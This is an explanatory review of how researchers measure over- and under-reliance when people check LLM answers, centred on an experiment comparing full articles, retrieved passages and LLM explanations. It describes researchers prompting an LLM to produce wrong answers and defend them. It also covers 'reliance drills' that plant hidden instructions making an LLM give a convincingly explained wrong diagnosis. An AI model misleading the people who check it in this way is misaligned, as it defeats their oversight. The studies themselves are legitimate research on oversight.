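# Over-reliance and under-reliance when people check AI answers against supporting evidence

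## What are over-reliance and under-reliance, and how are they measured?

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Both terms come from research on automation, where psychologists and engineers have studied these errors since the 1990s. They now apply to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, whose fluent text can contain invented facts. Companies that build products on LLMs often give users supporting material and leave them to find such mistakes. In a verification task, a person uses this material to judge whether a given AI answer is correct.

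Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a verification task with 162 members of the public. The researchers had used an LLM to extract five details from each of three news articles about threatened animals, including where the study took place, what digital technology the scientists used and what they found. One article was about the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland. For the technology, a participant might see camera traps, which is correct, or drones with thermal-imaging cameras, which is wrong. For the main finding, the correct answer was that leaving carrion out for predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. Participants can't tell from the wording whether an answer is wrong, so they have to consult the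 supporting material before clicking a tick or a cross. Since they can accept or reject an answer that is either correct or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct (camera traps) | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| The answer is wrong (drones) | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, in each case. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition but notes that the literature does not define the term well.

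Researchers must know whether each AI answer is correct before they can sort decisions into the four cells. Irons and colleagues found that all fifteen answers the LLM first produced were correct, so they prompted the same model for plausible but incorrect ones. They edited these to match the correct answers in format and detail, and set the mix so that about 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

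Supporting material takes several forms. LLM-based search engines such as Perplexity link to the full source. Elicit, which extracts data from research papers, shows retrieved passages that lie close to the answer. Other systems add an LLM-written explanation or a score for the model's confidence. Many kinds of people check AI answers. Data curators check tables that LLMs have compiled for systematic reviews or from patients' health records. Lawyers check details that software has pulled from very large collections of documents, and errors can become public when they don't check. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly included six LLM-generated citations to nonexistent cases. Fact-checkers compare claims with sources. AI companies also pay people to rate their models' outputs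 and then train on the ratings, so a rater who accepts a wrong answer helps train the model to repeat it. Ibrahim and colleagues point to evidence that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

### Trust and reliance

The distinction between over-reliance and under-reliance goes back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who classified the ways people use automation. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, what they called misuse corresponds to over-reliance, and disuse to under-reliance. People may underuse a machine because they overrate their own ability, or because they have seen it make mistakes and avoid it afterwards, even where it would have helped them.

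Lee and See (2004) explain the role of belief in reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People over-trust a system when their trust exceeds its capability and distrust it when their trust falls short.

Reliance is an action that an observer can record. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the example of a bank adviser to show how reliance differs from trust. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or may generally trust the adviser but reject a particular recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do, none of which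 requires much trust.

Questionnaires about trust predict reliance only partly. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants who rated the AI as more trustworthy also accepted more of its answers (r = .57). Trust ratings thus account for about a third of the variation in acceptance, and some of that may come from the design, because groups given different supporting material differed in both trust and acceptance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a weaker correlation (r = .425) between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which leaves over 80% of the variation unexplained. Even a perfect correlation between trust and acceptance would not show that people accept the right answers, because those who trust the AI more would also accept more of its wrong answers unless their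 trust varied with the quality of each answer.

### Acceptance, discrimination and the criterion

The simplest behavioural measure is the acceptance rate, the share of all AI answers, correct or not, that a person accepts. It is misleading on its own. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct. A checker who judges every answer correctly accepts 70. A checker who never opens the supporting material and accepts 70 answers at random has the same acceptance rate. On average, this random checker accepts 49 correct answers and rejects 9 wrong ones, and so is right only 58 times. Accepting every answer without looking would have been right 70 times. A checker who accepts all 30 wrong answers and 40 of the correct ones also has a 70% acceptance rate, but is right only 40 times.

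Irons and colleagues treated 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate in their study, since about 70% of the answers were correct, and tested each group's rate against it. A rate above or below 70% shows that people made errors and which kind of error was more frequent. A rate of 70% shows very little, because people could have accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones in equal numbers, so it matters that Irons and colleagues also reported how often participants caught the wrong answers.

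Two rates do the work that one cannot. The correct-acceptance rate, H, is the share of correct answers that a person accepts. The false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. F measures over-reliance directly, and 1 − H measures under-reliance. If p stands for the share of answers that are correct, then

acceptance rate = pH + (1 − p)F

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

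Many different pairs of H and F produce the same acceptance rate. A study that reports accuracy as well, and says how many of its answers were correct, gives readers enough to solve for both:

H = (accuracy + acceptance rate − 1 + p) / 2p

F = (acceptance rate − accuracy + 1 − p) / 2(1 − p)

The random checker's accuracy of 0.58 and acceptance rate of 0.70 give H = F = 0.70, which shows that the checker is guessing.

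H and F still mix how well a person tells correct answers from wrong ones with how ready that person is to accept anything at all. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as picking out a faint signal from noise, pulls the two apart. In this theory each answer, once the person has checked it, leaves an impression that is more or less favourable. The impressions left by correct answers and those left by wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for correct answers higher up the scale. The person accepts every answer whose impression lies above some cut-off. Discrimination, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, in the same units, counted from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from the observed rates:

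d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z(x) gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share x of the area under the curve lies. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. When d′ is 0, the person accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, as the random checker does. A negative c means the cut-off is below the midpoint and the person leans towards accepting answers, while a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them.

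Suppose a lenient checker has H = 0.90 and F = 0.30, and a strict one has H = 0.70 and F = 0.10. Both have a d′ of about 1.81, so they tell correct answers from wrong ones equally well, but c is about −0.38 for the lenient checker and +0.38 for the strict one. On the 100 answers above, the lenient checker rejects 7 correct answers and accepts 9 wrong ones, so it is right 84 times. The strict checker rejects 21 correct answers and accepts 3 wrong ones, so it is right 76 times. The lenient checker is right more often because most of the answers are correct, but the strict checker would be better if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

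The distinction between c and d′ matters when judging whether people have become better at checking. A warning that makes people suspicious of everything lowers both F and H, which shifts c but may leave d′ unchanged. An aid that makes people more accepting of everything raises both F and H. A score that pools correct and incorrect advice can hide this, because when most of the advice is correct, people can raise the score just by accepting more of it. In the experiments of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Explanations made people follow the advice more, but the researchers found no sign that this effect differed between correct and incorrect advice. Participants overrode incorrect advice at similar rates, 40.0% without explanations and 37.7%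 with them.

A checker who catches every wrong answer has no finite d′, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. This happens easily when people see few wrong answers. In the study by Irons and colleagues, each person judged fifteen answers, of which four or five were typically wrong. To avoid the problem, analysts usually add half a case to each cell before computing the rates, or fit a single statistical model to all participants. The formulas also assume that the two curves are equally wide. If wrong answers vary more than correct ones in how suspicious they look, the computed d′ will change even when only the cut-off has moved.

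### Measures that need the person's own answer

H and F do not show whether the AI answer changed the person's own answer. A person who accepts a correct answer may have learnt it from the AI system or already known it. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as the main disadvantage of measuring reliance by the share of correct advice people follow and the share of wrong advice they reject. They also see an ethical difference between a person who makes an error because of AI advice and one who would have made the same error alone.

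In their alternative, the person answers alone, sees the AI advice, and then answers again. The first answer, the advice, and the second answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, because nobody can tell then whose judgement the person relied on. They compute two shares from the other four.

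- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct. It is the share of these in which the person adopts the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps to the original answer.

Under-reliance is 1 minus relative AI reliance, and over-reliance is 1 minus relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues describe a score of 1 on both measures as a theoretical goal, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise.

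They tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant saw sixteen reviews, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong on half of them, although the classifier giving the advice was normally 86% accurate. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with highlighting and 29.6% without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = .05). Relative self-reliance did not differ reliably, at 69.5% with highlighting and 71.9% without it. Average trust in the AI was almost identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), despite the difference in AI reliance.

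In the group without highlighting studied by Schemmer and colleagues, people who were right switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of cases (a relative self-reliance of 71.9%), while people who were wrong switched to correct advice in 29.6%. Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates look more like a general reluctance to switch. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which uses the same two-stage procedure with advice from LLMs, compares the two rates using an appropriate reliance ratio, which divides the rate at which people adopt correct advice by the rate at which they adopt wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that correctness made no difference. Calculated from the group averages of Schemmer and colleagues, the ratio is about 1.05 without highlighting and 1.27 with it. By this measure, people without highlighting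 barely distinguished correct from wrong advice, and people with highlighting did so a little better.

The two shares can also move in opposite directions, so reporting only one can hide a loss in the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed the features behind the AI's output. But they also produced lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, by 1.0% to 24.6%.

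These measures require a first answer that the participant can switch from, and verification tasks often do not collect one. A participant who checks the capercaillie table sees the AI answer from the start and never says beforehand what technology the scientists used. Researchers could ask for a first answer, but the participant would then have to read the article and extract the detail, which is the work the AI system was supposed to save. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also change how much people rely on the AI. H and F, by contrast, require only the final decision and the truth.

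Another definition of over-reliance has the same difficulty. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, note that no method of measuring over-reliance is universally accepted. They count users as over-reliant only if they follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better alone. A participant who accepts the drones has over-relied in the ordinary sense, but meets this definition only if they would otherwise have found the camera traps.

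Hunter and colleagues propose detecting such cases at work with a reliance drill, which resembles the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. An investigator secretly plants mistakes in the AI assistance that employees use and records who reports them. In their example, an instruction hidden from the user makes an LLM name the wrong heart condition for a patient, with a convincing explanation, and a medical student passes the drill by noticing the mistake. The drill measures only F, so a student who reported every diagnosis as mistaken would also pass. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may over-correct after a drill and become under-reliant. An investigator would detect this only by also counting the correct answers that staff reject.

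### Reliance as lost payoff

Counting errors also treats all errors alike. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that following wrong advice is a small mistake when the AI and the person were about equally likely to be right, and a serious one when the person was clearly more likely to be right. They therefore measure reliance by the loss it causes. Their reliance level is the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each source is to be right in each case and always picks the better one. A person over-relies when their level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies when it is lower, so in this framework the two terms describe a pattern over many cases, not a single decision.

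The calculation uses four expected payoffs:

- R₀, the baseline, from always following whichever source is better on average, the AI or the person.
- R, the benchmark, from picking the better source in each case.
- Rᵐ, from an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but can choose in which cases.
- B, what the real person achieves.

The difference R − R₀ is the most anyone could gain from combining the two sources. Reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀), is the share of this gain lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀), is the share lost by following it in the wrong cases.

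Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 questions, the AI is right on 60 of them and the person on the other 40, and each right answer earns one point. Always following the AI earns 60, and perfect selection earns 100. The person follows the AI 80 times, in 50 cases where it is right and 30 where it is wrong, and scores 60: 50 points from the AI's answers and 10 from their own. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 80 times would follow it in all 60 cases where it is right and 20 where it is wrong, and would score 80. Reliance loss is then (100 − 80)/40 = 0.5, and discrimination loss is (80 − 60)/40 = 0.5. Advice to follow the AI less often would address only the reliance loss, which is half of the total.

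Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way and changed the diagnosis for one of them. In that study, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI recommendations. Explanations brought no measurable gain, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from adding their judgement, which made the task a poor test of whether people and AI complement each other.

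The two losses measure roughly what c and d′ measure, but they also take payoffs into account. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark by assuming that the right choice in every case could be known from the information on display. This assumption sets R to its highest possible value and could inflate discrimination loss, although they report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. Their framework also requires the person's own answer to each question, so it does not directly apply to most verification tasks.

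### What researchers measure in practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how experiments measure appropriate reliance and finds no settled practice. It covers 22 studies published since 2018, selected from 729 search results. Ten of these judge people's decisions against the correctness of the AI advice, as H and F do. Ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assess whether the technology dominates the person's decision for better or worse. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, is the accuracy of the final decision, which cannot distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance. Thirteen studies report over-reliance and only eight report under-reliance, an imbalance the review lists among the gaps in the field. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching of answers, so practice in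 the wider literature is probably worse than these figures suggest.

The evidence is also narrow in other ways. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI system instead of building one. Twenty asked people to answer before they saw the advice, while only four, some of them parts of larger studies, showed the advice from the start, as a verification task does. Most of the tasks had a fixed right answer, and the person could accept or reject the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly criticize research on LLMs, where experiments have mostly asked people to judge whether single factual statements are true. Much of what LLMs produce is partly right. For example, an answer about the capercaillie that gave the correct fall in nest predation but the wrong increase in chicks would fit none of the four outcomes, and a participant who could only mark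 it with a tick or a cross could not show which half to keep.

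## What happens when the same answers are checked with three kinds of supporting material?

Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published the experiment with the capercaillie article in March 2026. To test how the kind of supporting material affects people who check AI answers, they divided their 162 participants into three groups of 54. One group checked each answer against the full article, one against three passages from it, and one against an LLM's explanation.

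Participants knew that an AI system had produced the answers, which they saw in a table. A button beside each answer opened a side panel with the supporting material. They could check the five answers for an article in any order, and after each tick or cross they rated how sure they were from 1 to 5. At the end they filled in a questionnaire about trust, workload and how useful the material was. They all lived in the United States and had signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiment took 17 minutes on average.

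### How the researchers made the answers and the material

The LLM that extracted the answers was gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). According to OpenAI, it is about a sixth the size of the larger one. The same model wrote the wrong answers on request, and a researcher edited them. These answers may not resemble the errors an LLM makes without being asked to, such as leaving out one item of a list, and the experiment does not show which kind is easier to catch.

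The first group saw the article as a PDF file, which they could scroll and search. The PDF was always sufficient to tell whether an answer was correct, because the researchers had used only details found in all three articles.

For the second group, the researchers retrieved three paragraphs per answer with BM25, a formula that search engines have used for decades. BM25 scores each paragraph by the words it shares with a query. A shared word counts for more if few other paragraphs contain it, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long paragraphs lose some of their score. The query consisted of the AI answer and the name of the detail, such as "digital technology used", so a correct answer and its wrong counterpart each had their own set of paragraphs. The researchers chose three paragraphs as a rule of thumb, in case the first was not relevant, without giving people too much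 to read.

BM25 matches words without regard to their meaning. A query about drones with thermal-imaging cameras contains several words that a paragraph about camera traps would lack, so that paragraph could rank below others that don't mention equipment. Participants in this group could not open the article to look for the missing paragraph.

The third group read explanations from the same model that had written the answers. The researchers gave the model the article and the answer, then told it to explain its reasoning and justify why the answer was appropriate, even when the answer was wrong. Sometimes the model instead explained why a wrong answer was incorrect, and the researchers kept these explanations. Most explanations therefore included a verdict, a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, and the prompt pushed that verdict towards "correct". This group could not see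 the article either.

Participants in the third group read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, which suggests an independent and impartial check. The explanations actually came from the same model that produced the answer, and it had been instructed to defend that answer. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to accept the answers the explanations supported, so part of the effect in this group may come from what people believed about the explanations rather than from their content.

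### What the three groups did

| | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Confidence in own judgement (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting material (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
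| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

The acceptance rates differed most. All three differences between groups were statistically significant, and the largest, between explanations and passages, was 1.9 standard deviations. Irons and colleagues treated a 70% acceptance rate as appropriate. By that standard, people with explanations accepted too many answers and people with passages too few, while people with the full article accepted close to 70%.

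Accuracy was about five percentage points lower with the explanations than with the full article, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .08). Irons and colleagues conclude that passages and explanations saved time without harming accuracy. The evidence for that is weak, because they chose group sizes to detect medium effects, and a study of this size could easily miss a loss of a few points. Such a loss would matter to a company that checks thousands of extracted details.

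Both shorter forms of material saved time. People took 28% less time per answer with passages than with the full article, and 45% less with explanations. These times cover only correct judgements, so they leave out every wrong answer that someone accepted in haste. They may still slightly overstate the time saved by explanations. About 85% of the correct judgements in that group were acceptances, compared with 74% for the full article and 71% for passages. If people accept a correct answer faster than they reject a wrong one, the higher share of acceptances explains part of the gap.

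Participants with explanations were as sure of their judgements as the other participants, although they missed far more of the wrong answers. If a system had sent answers to a second checker only when users said they were unsure, this group's confidence ratings would have given little warning of these errors.

People trusted the explanations no more than others trusted the article or the passages, but those with explanations trusted the AI markedly more. Across all participants, trust in the supporting material was unrelated to how many answers they accepted (r = .06), whereas those who trusted the AI's answers more also tended to accept more of them. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accept most answers infer that the AI must be accurate, and that this trust may then make them check less critically. The first suggestion is almost a matter of logic, since a participant who has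 accepted thirteen of fifteen answers has judged the AI right thirteen times. The second remains open because the questionnaire measured trust only once, after the last answer, so it cannot show whether trust influenced the earlier judgements.

### Working out the two errors

Accuracy and the acceptance rate together determine how many errors of each kind a group made. Out of 100 answers, 70 are correct. The number a group accepts minus 70 equals the wrong answers it accepted (over-reliance) minus the correct answers it rejected (under-reliance). These two kinds of error add up to 100 minus the group's accuracy. For the group with explanations, the difference is 16.5 and the sum is 19.2, which gives about 18 cases of over-reliance and 1 of under-reliance per 100 answers.

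The formulas for H and F do the same work. With 70% of the answers correct they become

H = (accuracy + acceptance rate − 0.3) / 1.4

F = (acceptance rate − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the group with explanations, H = (0.808 + 0.865 − 0.3) / 1.4 = 0.981 and F = (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.595. z(0.981) is about 2.07 and z(0.595) is about 0.24, so d′ is 2.07 − 0.24 = 1.83 and c is −(2.07 + 0.24)/2, or about −1.15. The table gives the results for all three groups. Irons and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, and all the figures here are calculated from their group averages.

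| | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Correct answers rejected, per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Correct-acceptance rate, H | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| False-acceptance rate, F | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Criterion, c | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |

People with explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers they saw, more than twice the share for people with the full article and three times the share for people with passages. They also accepted nearly all the correct answers, which offset those errors and kept their accuracy similar to that of the other groups. Discrimination ranges only from 1.83 to 1.97 across the table, while the criterion varies by more than one standard deviation. On these figures, the kind of material changed how ready people were to accept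 an answer far more than it changed how well they told correct answers from wrong ones.

*Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), in which people sorted images into hazardous and safe ones, describes each person's leaning with a related measure, β, which equals e raised to the power c × d′. Applied to AI answers, β is how common an impression exactly at the person's cut-off is among correct answers, divided by how common it is among wrong ones. It is about 0.50 for the full article, 0.88 for passages and 0.12 for explanations.

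Multiplying β by 7/3, the ratio of correct to wrong answers in the experiment, gives the odds that an answer at the cut-off is correct. For people with the full article, the chance is about 54%, close to the 50% cut-off that someone should use if they only want to be right as often as possible. People with passages rejected answers that had up to a 67% chance of being correct, while people with explanations accepted answers that had as little as a 22% chance. Leaning towards acceptance makes sense when most answers are correct, so the negative c of the full-article group is not a sign of carelessness. How far to lean would change if errors were rarer than 30%.

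### How well the reconstruction holds up

Irons and colleagues report a result that can be used to check the calculated rates. When they scored each group on the wrong answers alone, people with explanations caught significantly fewer than people with the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) or passages (by 1.78). The reconstruction gives the same order, with about 74% of wrong answers caught with the full article, 81% with passages and 40% with explanations. Its gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points also match the reported effects if individual scores had standard deviations of about 28 and 23 points. Those values are plausible because chance alone would produce more than 20 points of spread when each person judges only four or five wrong answers.

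The d′ of the group with explanations is the least certain number in the table. This group's H is so close to 1 that a small change in the assumed share of wrong answers changes z(H) a lot. Fifteen answers cannot split exactly 70 to 30, and the researchers also dropped some articles from the data. If 28% of the answers this group judged had been wrong, its d′ would be about 1.6, and if 32% had been wrong, about 2.3. The d′ of each of the other two groups would change by less than 0.1. Explanations may therefore have reduced discrimination somewhat or even improved it. The false-acceptance rate stays between 59% and 60% across this range, and c stays below −1, so the large shift towards acceptance does not depend on the exact split.

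Averaging over people causes a second problem. If everyone in a group has a d′ of 2, but half have a criterion of −2 and half a criterion of −0.3, the average H is 0.95 and the average F is 0.54, which give a d′ of only 1.55. A group whose members differ widely in how lenient they are will look worse at telling answers apart than any member is. Calculating d′ for each person would avoid this but needs the raw counts and the half-case correction for perfect scores. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, applies this correction only to rates of 0 or 1. Under this rule, a participant who accepted all 11 correct answers and 2 of the 4 wrong ones would have an H of 11.5/12 and a d′ of 1.73. Perfect scores on correct answers must have been common with explanations,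 since an H of 0.98 means that the group of 54 rejected a correct answer only about eleven times in total. The correction would lower this group's d′ and averaging over individuals would probably raise it, so only the original data could show which effect is larger.

This group's d′ may also partly reflect the model's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, rather than the participants' ability. Without the article, participants could judge an answer only by the explanation and what they already knew. Suppose the model had defended 60% of the wrong answers and admitted the error in the other 40%. People who followed every explanation would then have accepted all the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which is nearly what this group did. They would have had a reasonably high d′ without using any judgement of their own. How much of the group's performance arose this way depends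 on how often the model departed from its prompt by admitting an error.

*Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) reports the same pattern. Explanations added after an LLM's answer, and the LLM's displayed reasoning, made people more likely to accept its predictions whether or not they were correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), however, LLM explanations helped people judge both correct and wrong answers to LSAT questions. People agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers when they saw explanations and 62.5% when they saw only the answers. They also recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers with explanations, compared with 27.5% without. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so participants could check each step of the explanation against the text, whereas participants who saw explanations in the CSIRO experiment had no text to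 check them against.

Comparing H and F across studies takes some care. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also defines H and F as the probabilities of accepting correct and incorrect advice, and it uses the same model with two equally wide curves. But it counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Accepting the advice then means giving up one's own answer, so acceptance rates should generally be lower than in a verification task, where people have not committed to an answer.

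### Simple and synthesized answers

The differences between the groups came mostly from the harder answers. Irons and colleagues divided the five details into simple and synthesized answers. The simple answers were the location of the study and the digital technology, which an article might state in a few words. The synthesized answers were the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions, which are lists or summaries that draw on several parts of the text. Overall, participants were less accurate and less confident on synthesized answers.

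On simple answers, accuracy did not detectably differ between the three kinds of material. The only reliable difference in acceptance was that people accepted more answers with explanations than with passages, by about half a standard deviation. On synthesized answers, this difference grew to two standard deviations, and people also accepted far more answers with explanations than with the full article. Accuracy on synthesized answers was significantly lower with explanations than with the full article (p = .02). It was also lower with passages than with the full article, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .08). These differences are less visible in the overall accuracy scores, which pool both types of answer.

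The directions of these differences show which errors people made, even without the exact percentages. H rises with the sum of accuracy and the acceptance rate. On synthesized answers, both were lower for people with passages than for people with the full article, so people with passages must have rejected more of the correct answers. F rises with the acceptance rate and falls as accuracy rises. People with explanations accepted more answers and were right less often, so they must have accepted more of the wrong ones. Both inferences assume that the groups saw the same mix of correct and wrong synthesized answers, and the inference about passages also depends on a difference in accuracy that could be due to chance.

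An answer about the main finding of the capercaillie article shows why length might matter. To accept it, a checker has to confirm both the fall in nest predation and the rise in chicks per hen. If the two figures are in different paragraphs and BM25 retrieves only one of them, the passages neither confirm nor contradict the rest of the answer. The explanation can include both figures in a couple of sentences, but the reader cannot tell whether they come from the article.

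Irons and colleagues offer a reason for each tendency and label both as speculation. People with explanations may have accepted the ready-made answer to avoid mental effort when checking was demanding. People with passages may have preferred to reject an answer when the passages were not enough to confirm it. The experiment did not vary how much effort checking took, so it cannot test the first idea. The two groups did report almost the same workload, 9.5 with explanations and 9.7 with passages, although their acceptance rates differed by 22 points. If effort matters, it must act in combination with something else, such as the presence of a verdict.

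They also relate the overall result to older research on automation, which distinguishes machines that gather information from machines that recommend a decision. The first kind often helps people, while the second tends to make them worse at noticing and correcting the machine's errors. Passages belong to the first kind and explanations with a verdict to the second. The comparison is suggestive, but the passages and explanations in this experiment differed in much more than the verdict. The passages were in the article's own wording and could be irrelevant. The explanations were an LLM's account of the article, always addressed the answer and, unlike the passages, were introduced in the instructions as a check by another AI.

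### Whom and what the results cover

The participants were members of the public with no stake in the quality of the table. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators, who know how source documents are laid out and care about the result, might be less inclined to accept an LLM's explanation. Novices do some real curation, though, for example in genomics, where students and volunteers often take part. The articles were also short and written for a general audience. A long technical paper would take more time to search, so the full article might lose some of its advantage in accuracy and take even longer to check.

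Each participant had only one kind of material. Actual products often let users read an explanation or a passage and then open the source, so users with too little evidence can look further before accepting or rejecting an answer. In the experiment, participants who found nothing relevant in the three passages still had to click a tick or a cross. Some might have looked further if they could, so this forced choice may have caused some of their under-reliance.

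The researchers also removed data from people who seemed not to have used the material. They excluded an article if someone with the PDF never opened it, or if someone with passages or explanations opened the panel for fewer than four of the five answers. They also excluded any article that someone finished in under 30 seconds, and they replaced participants who lost two or more articles. The acceptance rates therefore describe people who at least opened what they were given. In ordinary use, some people never click the button, and these rates don't measure how many wrong answers they would accept. The rule was also looser for people with the PDF, because one click covered all five answers. A participant could look up a single detail, guess the other four and remain in the data.

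## Why does an explanation lead people to accept wrong answers?

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who checked answers against an LLM's explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong ones. An explanation could have this effect in at least four ways. It usually contains a verdict, which people who are unsure can adopt instead of reaching their own. It is fluent, and people may take good prose as a sign that the answer is right. It may include only evidence that supports the answer, in which case an explanation supporting the drones in the capercaillie table would leave out the camera traps. It may also make the AI system look competent and so raise trust in all its answers.

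Each cause would call for a different remedy. Designers could show the evidence without the verdict, or include arguments against an answer as well as for it. If people accept wrong answers because they trust the system in general, a warning about its error rate might help. Fluency would be the hardest cause to remedy, because it also makes explanations easy to read.

### Gathering information and making the decision

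*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding what a machine should do and what to leave to people. The framework distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

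A search program that retrieves passages automates only information gathering. An explanation also automates much of the analysis and, if it contains a verdict, the decision.

A reader's chance of noticing an error probably depends on which function went wrong. If the search program misses the paragraph about camera traps, the reader can see that none of the passages shown settles the question. If the verdict is wrong, the reader sees a finished judgement and needs a reason to overturn it. The framework therefore suggests that a wrong verdict should do more harm than a poor set of passages. But experiments seldom isolate the verdict, because an LLM's explanation normally contains both analysis and verdict.

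### When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested passages against explanations from GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Eighty people recruited through Prolific each judged 20 claims, 10 true and 10 false. The claims came from a collection whose writers had used Wikipedia to make statements meant to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

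Participants were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, nearly 1,900 words on average, which a search program had ranked as most relevant. A third saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT had written from the same ten paragraphs. A fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against it. The fifth saw the passages and the ordinary explanation, which cited the passages.

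Overall, people judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. Those with explanations took 1.01 minutes per claim, while those with passages took 2.53. Explanations thus cut the time by 60% without lowering overall accuracy. But ChatGPT's verdict was right on only 78% of the claims, and the comparison between explanations and passages changes when the results are split by whether the verdict was right.

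| Supporting material | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
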